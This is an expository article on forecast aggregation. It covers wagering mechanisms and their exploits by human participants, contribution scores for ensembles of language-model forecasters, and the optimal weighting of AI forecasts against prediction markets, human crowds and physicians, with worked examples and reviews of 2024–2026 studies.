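In a wagering mechanism, forecasters put up stakes along with their forecasts, and the organiser redistributes the money according to accuracy. One simple version pays each person

stake × (stake-weighted average error of everyone − own error)

The payments add up to zero, so the organiser needs no budget. With squared error, nobody can lose more than their stake, and someone who cares only about expected winnings does best by reporting honestly. Splitting a stake between two accounts with the same forecast doesn't change the total won or lost. But the mechanism rewards accuracy relative to the group, so it has the same weakness as the relative Brier score. Suppose three people stake equal amounts, and two of them report 90 and 50 percent. If the third reports the mean of those two forecasts, 70 percent, they gain about 0.027 per unit staked whether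 or not the event happens.

The first two could also profit by colluding. If both report 70 percent, their combined squared error falls by 0.08 whatever the outcome, so they gain at the expense of anyone else in the pool. The group's mean stays the same, but the organiser can no longer see that they disagreed. Numerai participants, by contrast, do not win one another's stakes, because the company funds the gains and destroys the losses.

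Stakes do help against puppet accounts. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who improves her relative score by creating extra accounts that make bad forecasts. This also works on leave-one-out scores. Suppose four people say 50 percent, a fifth says 80 percent, and the event happens. The fifth person's contribution is 0.056. If she adds a puppet account that forecasts 0 percent, her main account's contribution rises to 0.076, because the group has a larger error for her to correct. The group's error rises from 0.19 to 0.28. The puppet's contribution is −0.091, so she loses overall if the organiser charges for negative contributions, but she gains if the lowest payment is zero.

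In 2020, Numerai found linked accounts exploiting a similar asymmetry. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes three accounts that had each staked 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Their scores added to zero in every round, so their ordinary gains and losses roughly cancelled. But Numerai also paid a bonus to models near the top of the leaderboard without charging a matching penalty to those near the bottom. One account reached the top, and the combined stakes grew from 120 to 222 NMR.

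Numerai first decided to ban the accounts and reverse their earnings. It then let the owner keep the money and instead barred the accounts from the leaderboard and its bonus for 100 days, after which the bonus was due to end. It believed that participants should be free to respond to the incentives it set, and that it was responsible for designing a rule nobody could exploit.

The current payout limits leave a smaller asymmetry. If one owner puts equal stakes on two opposite models, the models cancel out in the meta-model and get opposite scores, so their payouts normally cancel too. But if the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, one model gains 150 percent of its stake and the other loses only 100 percent. The owner earns half of one stake while contributing nothing to the meta-model. Such large scores should be uncommon, and the reduction for changeable predictions may shrink the gain. Equal limits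 on gains and losses would remove it.

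## Choosing AI forecasters for an ensemble

An organiser who runs several language models and averages their forecasts can use contribution scores without worrying about exaggeration or puppet accounts, because nobody earns money from the scores. She still has to decide which models to run and how often to run each.

One early approach was to include as many models as possible. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked 12 language models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They queried each model three times within 48 hours after a question opened and took the median of all the answers. This median had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the human participants' median. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 31 questions the study could rule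 out only a gap larger than about 0.08. The tournament had 925 participants, but each human median may include forecasts from fewer people because the researchers recorded it soon after the question opened.

The crowd of models was more accurate than its average member, which scored about 0.23. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. Its lead could be luck, since the only significant differences between models involved the weakest one, Coral. The models also shared a bias, with forecasts averaging 57 percent when only 45 percent of the events happened.

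### Five forecasts from five models

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, looked for the best way to divide a maximum of five forecasts per question among five models. Four were general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Mantic had trained further on about 10,000 forecasting questions. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, this fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the other four.

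The test used 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025. Mantic gathered research on each question in advance and ran each model three times. The ensemble's forecast was a weighted mean, kept between 5 and 95 percent. Aitchison and colleagues scored it with Metaculus' baseline score, a version of the log score:

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

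A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and complete confidence in the right outcome scores 100.

No model could supply more than three of the five forecasts, which left 101 possible allocations. Aitchison and colleagues scored all of them to find the best team. They then measured each model's "replaceability", which is the best team's score minus the score of the best team that excludes the model. Despite the name, a high value means a model is hard to replace.

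| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost by excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, behind the fine-tuned model and Gemini 3 Pro, but it had the advantage of forecasting differently. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further away and about as accurate. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, but adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. The best mix of those three gave the fine-tuned model 56 percent of the weight.

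### Refilling the empty place

A leave-one-out score is calculated by removing one model and leaving the rest of the team unchanged. Replaceability lets the organiser choose a new team from the remaining models, so it measures what she would lose if a supplier withdrew a model and she rebuilt the team.

Advisors A, B and C from the earlier worked example show how much an advisor's leave-one-out score can differ from its replaceability. A and its copy B each have a mean squared error of 4. C has a mean squared error of 6, and its errors are independent of theirs. If the group has room for two advisors, A and C are one of the two best teams, with an error of 2.5. A's leave-one-out score in that team is 3.5, because C alone has an error of 6. But A's replaceability is zero, because B can take its place. C's replaceability is 1.5, since the best team without C is A and B, with an error of 4.

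B's replaceability is also zero, but dropping both A and B would leave only C, with its error of 6.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may be in the same position. Each scores near zero because the other can largely replace it, so the organiser can safely drop either one. Their scores do not measure the effect of dropping both. Only 12 of the 101 allocations exclude both models. The best of those might be almost as good as the winning team, if Kimi K2.5 can replace both, or it might be clearly worse. Aitchison and colleagues do not report its score, but calculating it would require no new forecasts. An organiser with several similar models should test the effect of removing them as a group as well as one at a time.

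### How much the Mantic result can support

Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, which favours a team that was lucky on those questions. The replaceability values have the same problem, because each compares the best of 101 allocations with the best of the 40 that exclude a given model. The value can therefore never be negative, and a model that helped only by chance can still get a positive one. Choosing the team on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would be a fairer test.

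The paper gives no confidence intervals. It treats the order of the models as robust and the sizes of the gaps as indicative, but a single question could have put Grok 4 on top. Suppose the other four forecasts were 5 percent, Grok 4 said 80 percent, and the event happened. Grok 4 would have raised the team's forecast from 5 to 20 percent and its score on that question by 200 points, which is 1.8 points when averaged over 113 questions. If the event had not happened, Grok 4 would have lowered the team's score by only 25 points. The averages alone don't show whether a model had one such success or a small advantage on many questions.

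The models' standalone scores were within a few points of one another, so differences between their forecasts strongly influenced which ones the team needed. In a pool with one much stronger model, as GPT-4 may have been in 2024, accuracy would matter more.

The limit of five forecasts also allowed more than five model runs. In the paper's formula, each model's forecast is the average of its three runs, so the winning team of four models used twelve runs. A team limited to five runs would have noisier forecasts. The maximum of three forecasts per model also prevented any team from taking all five from one model, which partly determined the finding that the best five-forecast team was a mixture. The separate tests of different weights support mixing more strongly because they included each model alone.

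The fine-tuned model may have had an unfair advantage. Thinking Machines dates the model's training questions from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period. No question was in both sets, but the model could still have learned something about events in mid-2025 from its training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' analyses, also notes that Mantic had not used this ensemble in live forecasting.

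### How closely models' forecasting errors agree

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured error correlation on a larger set of questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast to get the error, and found that two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions where this seemed likely.

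A correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters toss separate coins to choose between 30 and 50 percent for events that happen 40 percent of the time, their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from another study. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions.

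Spiro's figures for accuracy, bias and correlation imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best single model. The leave-one-out scores can be calculated from the same figures.

| Model | Brier score alone | Brier score of the other two averaged | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.012 |
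| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.150 | 0.000 |

Gemini and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but only Gemini noticeably improved the average. Its errors had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude's, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o's, and this small difference was enough to determine whether a third model was worth running.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Accuracy predicted this kind of agreement better than a shared developer did. One standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than 5 percentage points, while a shared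 developer added about 2. An organiser therefore has to measure how often models make the same errors on her own questions.

### Selecting a complementary team

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a team and tested them on new questions, which the Mantic study did not do. The teams answered multiple-choice questions. Another language model, the summariser, read the members' answers and reasoning and gave a final answer. Each method chose five members from 40 candidates, which came from eight models with five prompts each. The researchers used 400 questions to choose the team and the rest to score it.

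The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when all the models were available.

| Selection method | Mathematics | Causal reasoning | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate candidates | 37.7 | 77.7 | 74.6 |
| Most accurate model with all five prompts | 34.9 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Candidates that disagree, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Best addition to the team at each step | 65.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
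| No selection, all 40 candidates | 65.8 | 80.1 | 72.4 |

The step-by-step method starts with an empty team and repeatedly adds the model that most improves the summariser's accuracy. It ranked first or second among the ten methods in five of six tests. Three of the six tests included all the models, and three left out the strongest one. Selecting for disagreement was the weakest of the five methods above on two of the three subjects. On academic subjects, choosing the most accurate models worked slightly better than the step-by-step method.

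Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the five candidates with the highest estimated Shapley values. They tested this only on mathematics, where it did worse than the step-by-step method and needed 64,000 calls to the summariser instead of 16,000. One likely reason is that the models with the highest Shapley values can overlap, as A and its copy B do. The Shapley estimates were also rough, since each sampled group answered only 20 questions. An organiser who averages forecasts can avoid these calls by reusing stored forecasts.

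However, a summariser can use information that is lost when forecasts are averaged. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which two advisors and the summariser each hold a yes-or-no signal, and the right answer is yes when an odd number of the three signals are yes. Each advisor alone is no better than a coin toss, but with both, the summariser is right every time. With any other pair of advisors, it is right at most 90 percent of the time. An organiser who selected for accuracy or disagreement would choose a different pair, and one who only averages forecasts would have no use for these two advisors.

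*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* found that merging several answers from the best model often beat merging answers from different models, with a 6.6 percent improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues' results only partly agree. Giving one model five prompts was the second-best method for causal reasoning when the strongest model was unavailable, but the worst for mathematics. Combining repeated answers from one model reduces the random variation between its runs, but doesn't correct mistakes it makes every time.

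The right choice also depends on how the answers will be used. *FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects models to maximise the chance that at least one is correct. That makes sense if a later step can recognise the correct answer, but a simple average gives one good forecast among four bad ones only a fifth of the weight.

In its live tournaments, Metaculus has so far tested teams of bots selected by standalone score. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring 2026 tournament. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional forecasters, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored about −2. The four-bot team scored highest, but the differences among these teams were within the noise. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong, complementary bots next, since a bot that is excellent in one niche may rank too low overall to be selected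 by standalone score.

### When new models arrive

When Mantic's paper appeared in June 2026, some of the models in it already had successors. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt and ranked them against one another. GPT-5.1 came first, GPT-5.2 third, Grok 4.1 Fast sixth and Grok 4 eleventh.

Later Grok models, developed by xAI, have done well on their own. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that a preview of Grok 4.20 tied for second place on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, ahead of GPT-5. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 an xAI model was statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system in that report was an ensemble from the company Cassi AI.

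These rankings don't measure whether the newer Grok models still forecast differently from other models. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament also included Grok for its low correlation with other models, which suggests that Mantic's finding was not entirely due to chance. But if more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, Grok's contribution could shrink as its accuracy improves.

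General progress in AI models can also outweigh the benefit of a well-chosen team. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus' peer score, which is logarithmic like the baseline score but has a different scale. Grok 4's 1.7 baseline points convert to about 1.2 peer points, or roughly six weeks of progress. An organiser who keeps an old team because she has carefully measured its members' contributions could soon do worse than one who switches to newer models.

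A new model has no record of contributions, and old questions are a poor way to build one, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. New questions can take months to resolve. But the organiser can measure straight away how much the model disagrees with her ensemble. If she plans to give the new model a share w of the weight in a mean, she should prefer the candidate with the lowest value of

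its mean squared error − (1 − w) × its mean squared distance from the ensemble

The candidate improves the ensemble if this value is below the ensemble's own error. When w is one half, this is the earlier rule for averaging two forecasts. When w is one fifth, the distance is multiplied by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so disagreement matters more when a model has a small share of the weight.

Suppose two new models have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.16 on the same public benchmark, and their mean squared distances from the ensemble are 0.01 and 0.05. If either model would get a fifth of the weight, their values are 0.142 and 0.120, so the less accurate model is the better addition. The estimate assumes the benchmark scores carry over to the organiser's questions. She can replace it with a measured contribution as those questions resolve.

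## Adding an AI forecast to a human crowd or a prediction market

Many organisations already have a good forecast from a human crowd or a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. They have to decide how much weight, if any, to give an AI forecast as well. Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published *The Combination of Forecasts*. Bates and Granger combined two statistical forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the less accurate of two forecasts can still deserve some weight.

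### The best weight for two forecasts

Suppose a market and an AI both estimate a quantity, and neither is biased. Let s be the size of the market's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error), t the size of the AI's, and r the correlation between their errors. If the AI gets weight w and the market gets the rest, the mean squared error of the blend is

(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

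This is lowest when the AI's weight is

w = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

The bottom of the fraction is the mean squared distance between the two forecasts, which is positive unless they are identical. The AI therefore deserves a positive weight whenever rst is smaller than s², or

r < s/t

If the AI is less accurate than the crowd or market, adding its forecast improves accuracy only when the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. If the AI's errors are 25 percent larger than the market's, the correlation must be below 1/1.25 = 0.8.

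Suppose the market's error size is 1, the AI's is 1.25 and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Then rst is 0.75, and the AI's best weight is 0.25/1.0625, or about 0.235.

| AI's weight | Squared error of the blend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 |
| 0.235 | 0.941 |
| 0.4 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | 1.016 |
| 1 | 1.563 |

Adding the AI's forecast at the best weight cuts the squared error by about 6 percent, but a plain average is slightly less accurate than the market alone. The AI's leave-one-out score is 0.059 with the best weight and −0.016 with the plain average. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, so its contribution depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the information in its forecasts.

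The organiser can use an approximate weight for the AI forecast, because any weight below twice the best one improves on the market. Half the best weight gives three quarters of the possible gain.

She can estimate the best weight from past questions. If m is the market's forecast, a the AI's and y the outcome, it is

w = average of (y − m)(a − m) / average of (a − m)²

The numerator is positive when outcomes tend to fall on the AI's side of the market's forecast. If the best weight on the AI's forecast is zero, econometricians say the market's forecast "encompasses" the AI's, meaning the AI adds nothing to it. A test for encompassing checks whether the estimated weight differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

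For probabilities, the same weight follows from the two Brier scores and D, the mean squared distance between the forecasts:

w = ½ + (market's Brier score − AI's Brier score) / 2D

The AI should get some weight if its Brier score is worse than the market's by less than D. A leaderboard gives the two Brier scores but not D, so it can't show whether the AI should get any weight.

### The AIA Forecaster

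*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. For each question, ten AI agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. Because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent, a final step moves the result further away, for example from 70 to 81 percent.

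For their main test, Alur and colleagues used 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. This count excludes markets with little trading. They asked about each market as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. A second test used 76 market questions from ForecastBench. In both tests, they found the weights between 0 and 1 that gave the blend of AI and market forecasts the lowest Brier score.

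| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | AI's weight (95% interval) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

They scored each blend by leaving out one question at a time, fitting the weights to the other questions, and testing those weights on the omitted one.

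In the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price (p = 0.057) but still had a weight of one third in the best blend. That blend's error was about 4 percent lower than the market's. The scores and the weight imply that D was about 0.045, so the AI typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. They also imply that a plain average would have scored about 0.107, nearly as good as the best blend. Equal weights would have worked here because the AI was close enough to the market in accuracy, unlike the AI in the worked example.

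The interval probably understates the uncertainty. Five questions about the same market share one outcome, so the 1,610 questions contain much less information than 1,610 separate events would. Alur and colleagues give no interval for the blend's improvement itself.

Leaked outcomes are another concern, because the researchers asked the AI about past events and its search tools sometimes returned pages updated after the supposed date of the forecast. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of search results contained such leaks. When they removed suspect results on ForecastBench, the system's standalone score barely changed. But a contribution score is more sensitive to leaks, because a leaked outcome improves the combined forecast most where the market was wrong. Suppose the market gave an event 30 percent, the AI gave it 100 percent after finding a page that revealed the outcome,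 and the AI had a third of the weight. The squared error on that question would fall from 0.49 to 0.22. About 30 such questions out of 1,610 would account for the whole gain.

A live test used markets that were still open, which ruled out leaks. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the AI scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell them apart. The result supports the system's accuracy, but Alur and colleagues do not report a score for the AI and market forecasts combined on those markets.

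A weighted average may also understate what the AI could add. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and the market and the AI each reach 70 percent from independent evidence. The combined evidence supports 84 percent, but every weighted average of the two forecasts is 70 percent. Alur and colleagues chose the weighted average because its weights are easy to interpret, and say they were not looking for the best possible combination.

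### Blends that did not beat the market

Halawi and colleagues reported in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) that a blend of their AI system and a human crowd could beat either alone. They gave the AI a weight of 0.2. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged the forecasts of four newer models and blended the result with the market price at the same weight, but this did not help.

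| Forecast | Brier score, final forecasts | Brier score, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Blend, AI weight 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Blend, AI weight 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.205 |

These scores determine the best weight. For the final forecasts, D was about 0.034, but the models' Brier score was 0.043 worse than the market's, so no positive weight on the models would have helped. Over all forecasts, the best weight was close to zero. The market's forecasts encompassed, or very nearly encompassed, the models' forecasts.

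The next table applies the test from the worked example to both studies. The correlations and limits follow from the published scores and weights.

| Test | Error correlation | Limit for a positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| *ForecastGym*, final forecasts | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| *ForecastGym*, all forecasts | 0.94 | 0.94 |

All three correlations are high partly because both forecasters face the same unpredictable outcomes. The AIA Forecaster had two advantages: it was closer to the market in accuracy, and its errors were less correlated with the market's. The question sets also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the AIA Forecaster would have improved the blend in *ForecastGym*.

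A weight of 0.2 is a reasonable choice for an organiser with little data. With the AIA Forecaster, it would have achieved more than four fifths of the possible gain. In *ForecastGym*, it raised the Brier score by only 0.003 on final forecasts and 0.001 overall.

The best weight for the AI forecast may also change as an event approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with market prices at different times before resolution. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but market prices adjusted to late news faster and were more accurate near the end. If so, using the same weight throughout would give the AI too little influence early on and too much later.

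Anything an AI forecast adds to a market price may also be temporary. If traders start using the same AI, the price will already reflect its information, and adding its forecast again will add little. Alur and colleagues make the related point that widespread AI forecasting could make financial markets harder to predict.

### Forecasts made after seeing the price

An AI that sees the market price before it forecasts can get a good standalone score by copying that price. A copy has a D of zero, so it adds nothing to the market forecast. This matters for the ForecastBench row in the table of AIA results, where the market seemed to add nothing to the AI. The AI's score of 0.075 matches that of the version given market prices. Without them, the system scored 0.085 on the same questions. If the blend used the version with prices, the AI's forecast already included the market's contribution.

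ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's entries with that price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the price. Seeing the price greatly improved their scores, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

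A forecast can be worse than the market price it started from and still improve a blend, if it moves in the right direction but too far. Suppose the market price is 50 percent, the true chance is 60 percent, and a model's forecast is 75 percent. The model's expected squared error is 0.2625 and the market's is 0.25, but a blend that gives the model 40 percent of the weight equals the true chance. Dominus' comparison therefore shows that most entries score worse than the market, but not that they would add nothing to it.

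The date of the price also matters. On 3,175 resolved questions, the ten-day-old price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the price on the due date had 0.077. An AI with current news might improve on the old price just by using information that the current price already reflects. A fair test of the AI's contribution uses the price at the time of its forecast, and an AI that hasn't seen any price.

### SAGE

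Before language models could forecast well, researchers tried adding statistical models to a human crowd. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system built for an IARPA competition. Between April and November 2019, 547 people used SAGE to forecast 398 questions. Another 538 people forecast the same questions on a separate platform without machine forecasts.

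SAGE's best aggregate had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best aggregate from the human-only platform. (The competition's version of the score runs from 0 to 2.) That is a 10 percent improvement, but very little of it came from adding machine forecasts to the aggregate. Benjamin and colleagues rebuilt the advantage in steps:

| Step | Share of SAGE's advantage reached |
|---|---|
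| SAGE's aggregation method applied to the human-only platform's forecasts | 31% |
| SAGE's own participants added | 97% |
| Machine forecasts added | 100% |

SAGE's best aggregate included people from both platforms, about twice as many forecasters as its rival had. The last 3 percent is the leave-one-out score of the machine forecasts, because they were added last. This score may understate their influence. About two thirds of SAGE's participants could see a model's forecast on some questions before making their own, and the score measures only the value of adding the machine forecasts to the aggregate, not their effect on the people who saw them.

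On the questions that suited SAGE's strongest model, adding machine forecasts improved the aggregate's score by 2 to 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. The benefit was small even though people and machines did well on different questions. The correlation between one leading model's scores and the best human aggregate's was only 0.3. But the models also made a few very bad forecasts, often because of faulty data.

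Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. SAGE's best method gave one machine forecast the weight of eight average people on questions with a suitable data series, and four on others. At a weight of eight, the machine forecast makes up a tenth of the total if 72 average people have answered a question, and half if eight have. When Benjamin and colleagues removed forecasters at random, the aggregate with machine forecasts lost less accuracy than the one without them. An organiser could therefore gain more by using an AI on additional questions than by adding it to questions that many people have already answered.

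Ideally, the organiser would know in advance which questions the machine will get right. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of the questions and data that predicted this, but found no clear pattern. Late in the competition, a model trained to predict when a machine would beat the human aggregate scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Physicians and language models

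Evidence for adding people to AI is stronger in medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues combined more than 40,000 diagnoses from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students solve teaching cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. The researchers attribute this to the different kinds of errors that physicians and models make.

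An earlier paper, *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), combined only language models, on 200 cases from the same platform. Zöller and colleagues compared groups of physicians and models with groups of models alone, which shows what the physicians add.

Physicians can correct models' mistakes more easily when the models make different ones, which is especially useful in open-ended diagnosis because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose each advisor lists two diagnoses, and the group gives one point to the first and half a point to the second. One model lists appendicitis and then a kidney stone, and another lists an ovarian cyst and then a kidney stone. Each of the three diagnoses then has one point. A physician who puts a kidney stone first breaks the tie, even if her overall record is worse than either model's. If both models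 had put appendicitis first, she could not have outvoted them alone.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, so physicians may now add less, unless physicians rarely make the errors that remain.

In a simpler method, the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this method with showing people the AI's advice, and argues for keeping the judgments independent.

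Whether the tree improves on the AI alone depends on how accurate the people are. Suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, each person is right on 70 percent, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right 56 percent of the time and disagree 38 percent of the time. The second person settles 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, so the tree is right on 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 82.6 percent of cases. If people are right only 60 percent of the time, the tree's accuracy drops to 74.4 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. Errors that people share with the AI or with one another would also reduce the benefit.

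### Professional forecasters and bots in 2026

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human groups in some comparisons. In Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question over the ten-bot team was far from significant (p = 0.935). Wilson lists the bot team's earlier results, where zero again means a tie:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
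|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The best individual forecasters are still people, though four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The small change in the team score between the two seasons could easily be due to chance.

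The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also concluded in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial interest in the answer, but part of its objection is hard to dismiss. The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while new AI systems have kept joining it. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

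When an AI and a crowd are equally accurate, combining their forecasts can still reduce the error. The best weight for each is one half, and the squared error of the blend is (1 + r)/2 times that of either forecast, where r is the correlation between their errors. Blending removes 10 percent of the squared error when r is 0.8 and 2.5 percent when r is 0.95.

Metaculus' spring results suggest that its professional and bot teams had different strengths. The professionals scored higher on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots did better on 21 numerical questions and worse on 63 yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The analysis compared the teams but did not score a combined forecast. Doing so would need no new forecasts, because both teams answered the same questions.

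A developer could also try to make an AI's errors differ from people's, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts for this. One asks a model to make an estimate, predict whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and adjust its forecast in the opposite direction. Another tells it to produce errors that are negatively correlated with human errors. These prompts could cause the same exaggeration that contribution payments encourage. The organiser can instead give the model's honest forecast more weight and still use that forecast elsewhere.

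### What people add to an AI forecast

As AI forecasts improve, an organiser may start with the AI's forecast and ask whether to give the crowd's any weight. The formula is the same with the roles reversed. If the AI's error size is 1, the crowd's is 1.25 and the correlation is 0.6, the crowd should get a weight of 0.235. Giving it half the weight would make the combined forecast slightly worse than the AI's alone.

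There have been few direct tests of this in forecasting. The AIA study's smaller test is one, if a market price counts as a human judgment. The best weight for the market price was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.58, and adding the price to the AI's forecast made the forecast slightly worse. But the test had only 76 questions and the AI had probably seen the prices, so this is weak evidence that people add nothing.

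*PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that compared prediction markets with and without people. The experimenters trained software agents on 402 past attempts to replicate published findings, then ran markets on 30 new attempts in April 2023. Some markets had only agents, and others also included researchers from the relevant field. According to the review, the mixed markets matched or outperformed the agent-only ones. There were only five replications in each of six fields, so a few outcomes could have decided the result. The agents also used statistical features of each paper, and people might have less to add to today's language models.

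In these markets, agents received $500 and people $25, which limited how far one person could move the price. Different budgets could have raised or lowered people's measured contribution, even if everyone's information had stayed the same.

Good Judgment says that in a test on US interest-rate decisions, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts in response to news that contained no actual signal from the Federal Reserve, and were right. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. People would then be most useful when the market overreacts. But one favourable example from a company that sells human forecasts can't show how often that happens, or how often people fail to react when they should.

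People's time is also limited, so the organiser needs to know where their forecasts help most. In a simulation with SAGE's data, Benjamin and colleagues periodically dropped the weakest forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. Together, these steps removed 62 percent of the human forecasts and improved the Brier score of their plain average from 0.397 to 0.375. Dropping the weakest forecasters alone removed about 38 percent of the forecasts and gave 0.376, while removing about the same share at random gave 0.402. The simulation left out machine forecasts, so it doesn't show which people would add most to an AI. An organiser could find out by computing each person's leave-one-out score in a group that already includes the AI.

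## One AI advising every member of a crowd

An organiser who blends an AI forecast with a crowd's can choose how much weight the AI gets, but she loses that control if the members consult the AI before they forecast. Each member then decides how closely to follow it, and the weight that is best for one member's forecast can be far too high for the group's.

Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a variance of 4. An AI's error has a variance of 1 and is independent of theirs. A person who gives the AI weight w has an expected squared error of

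w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

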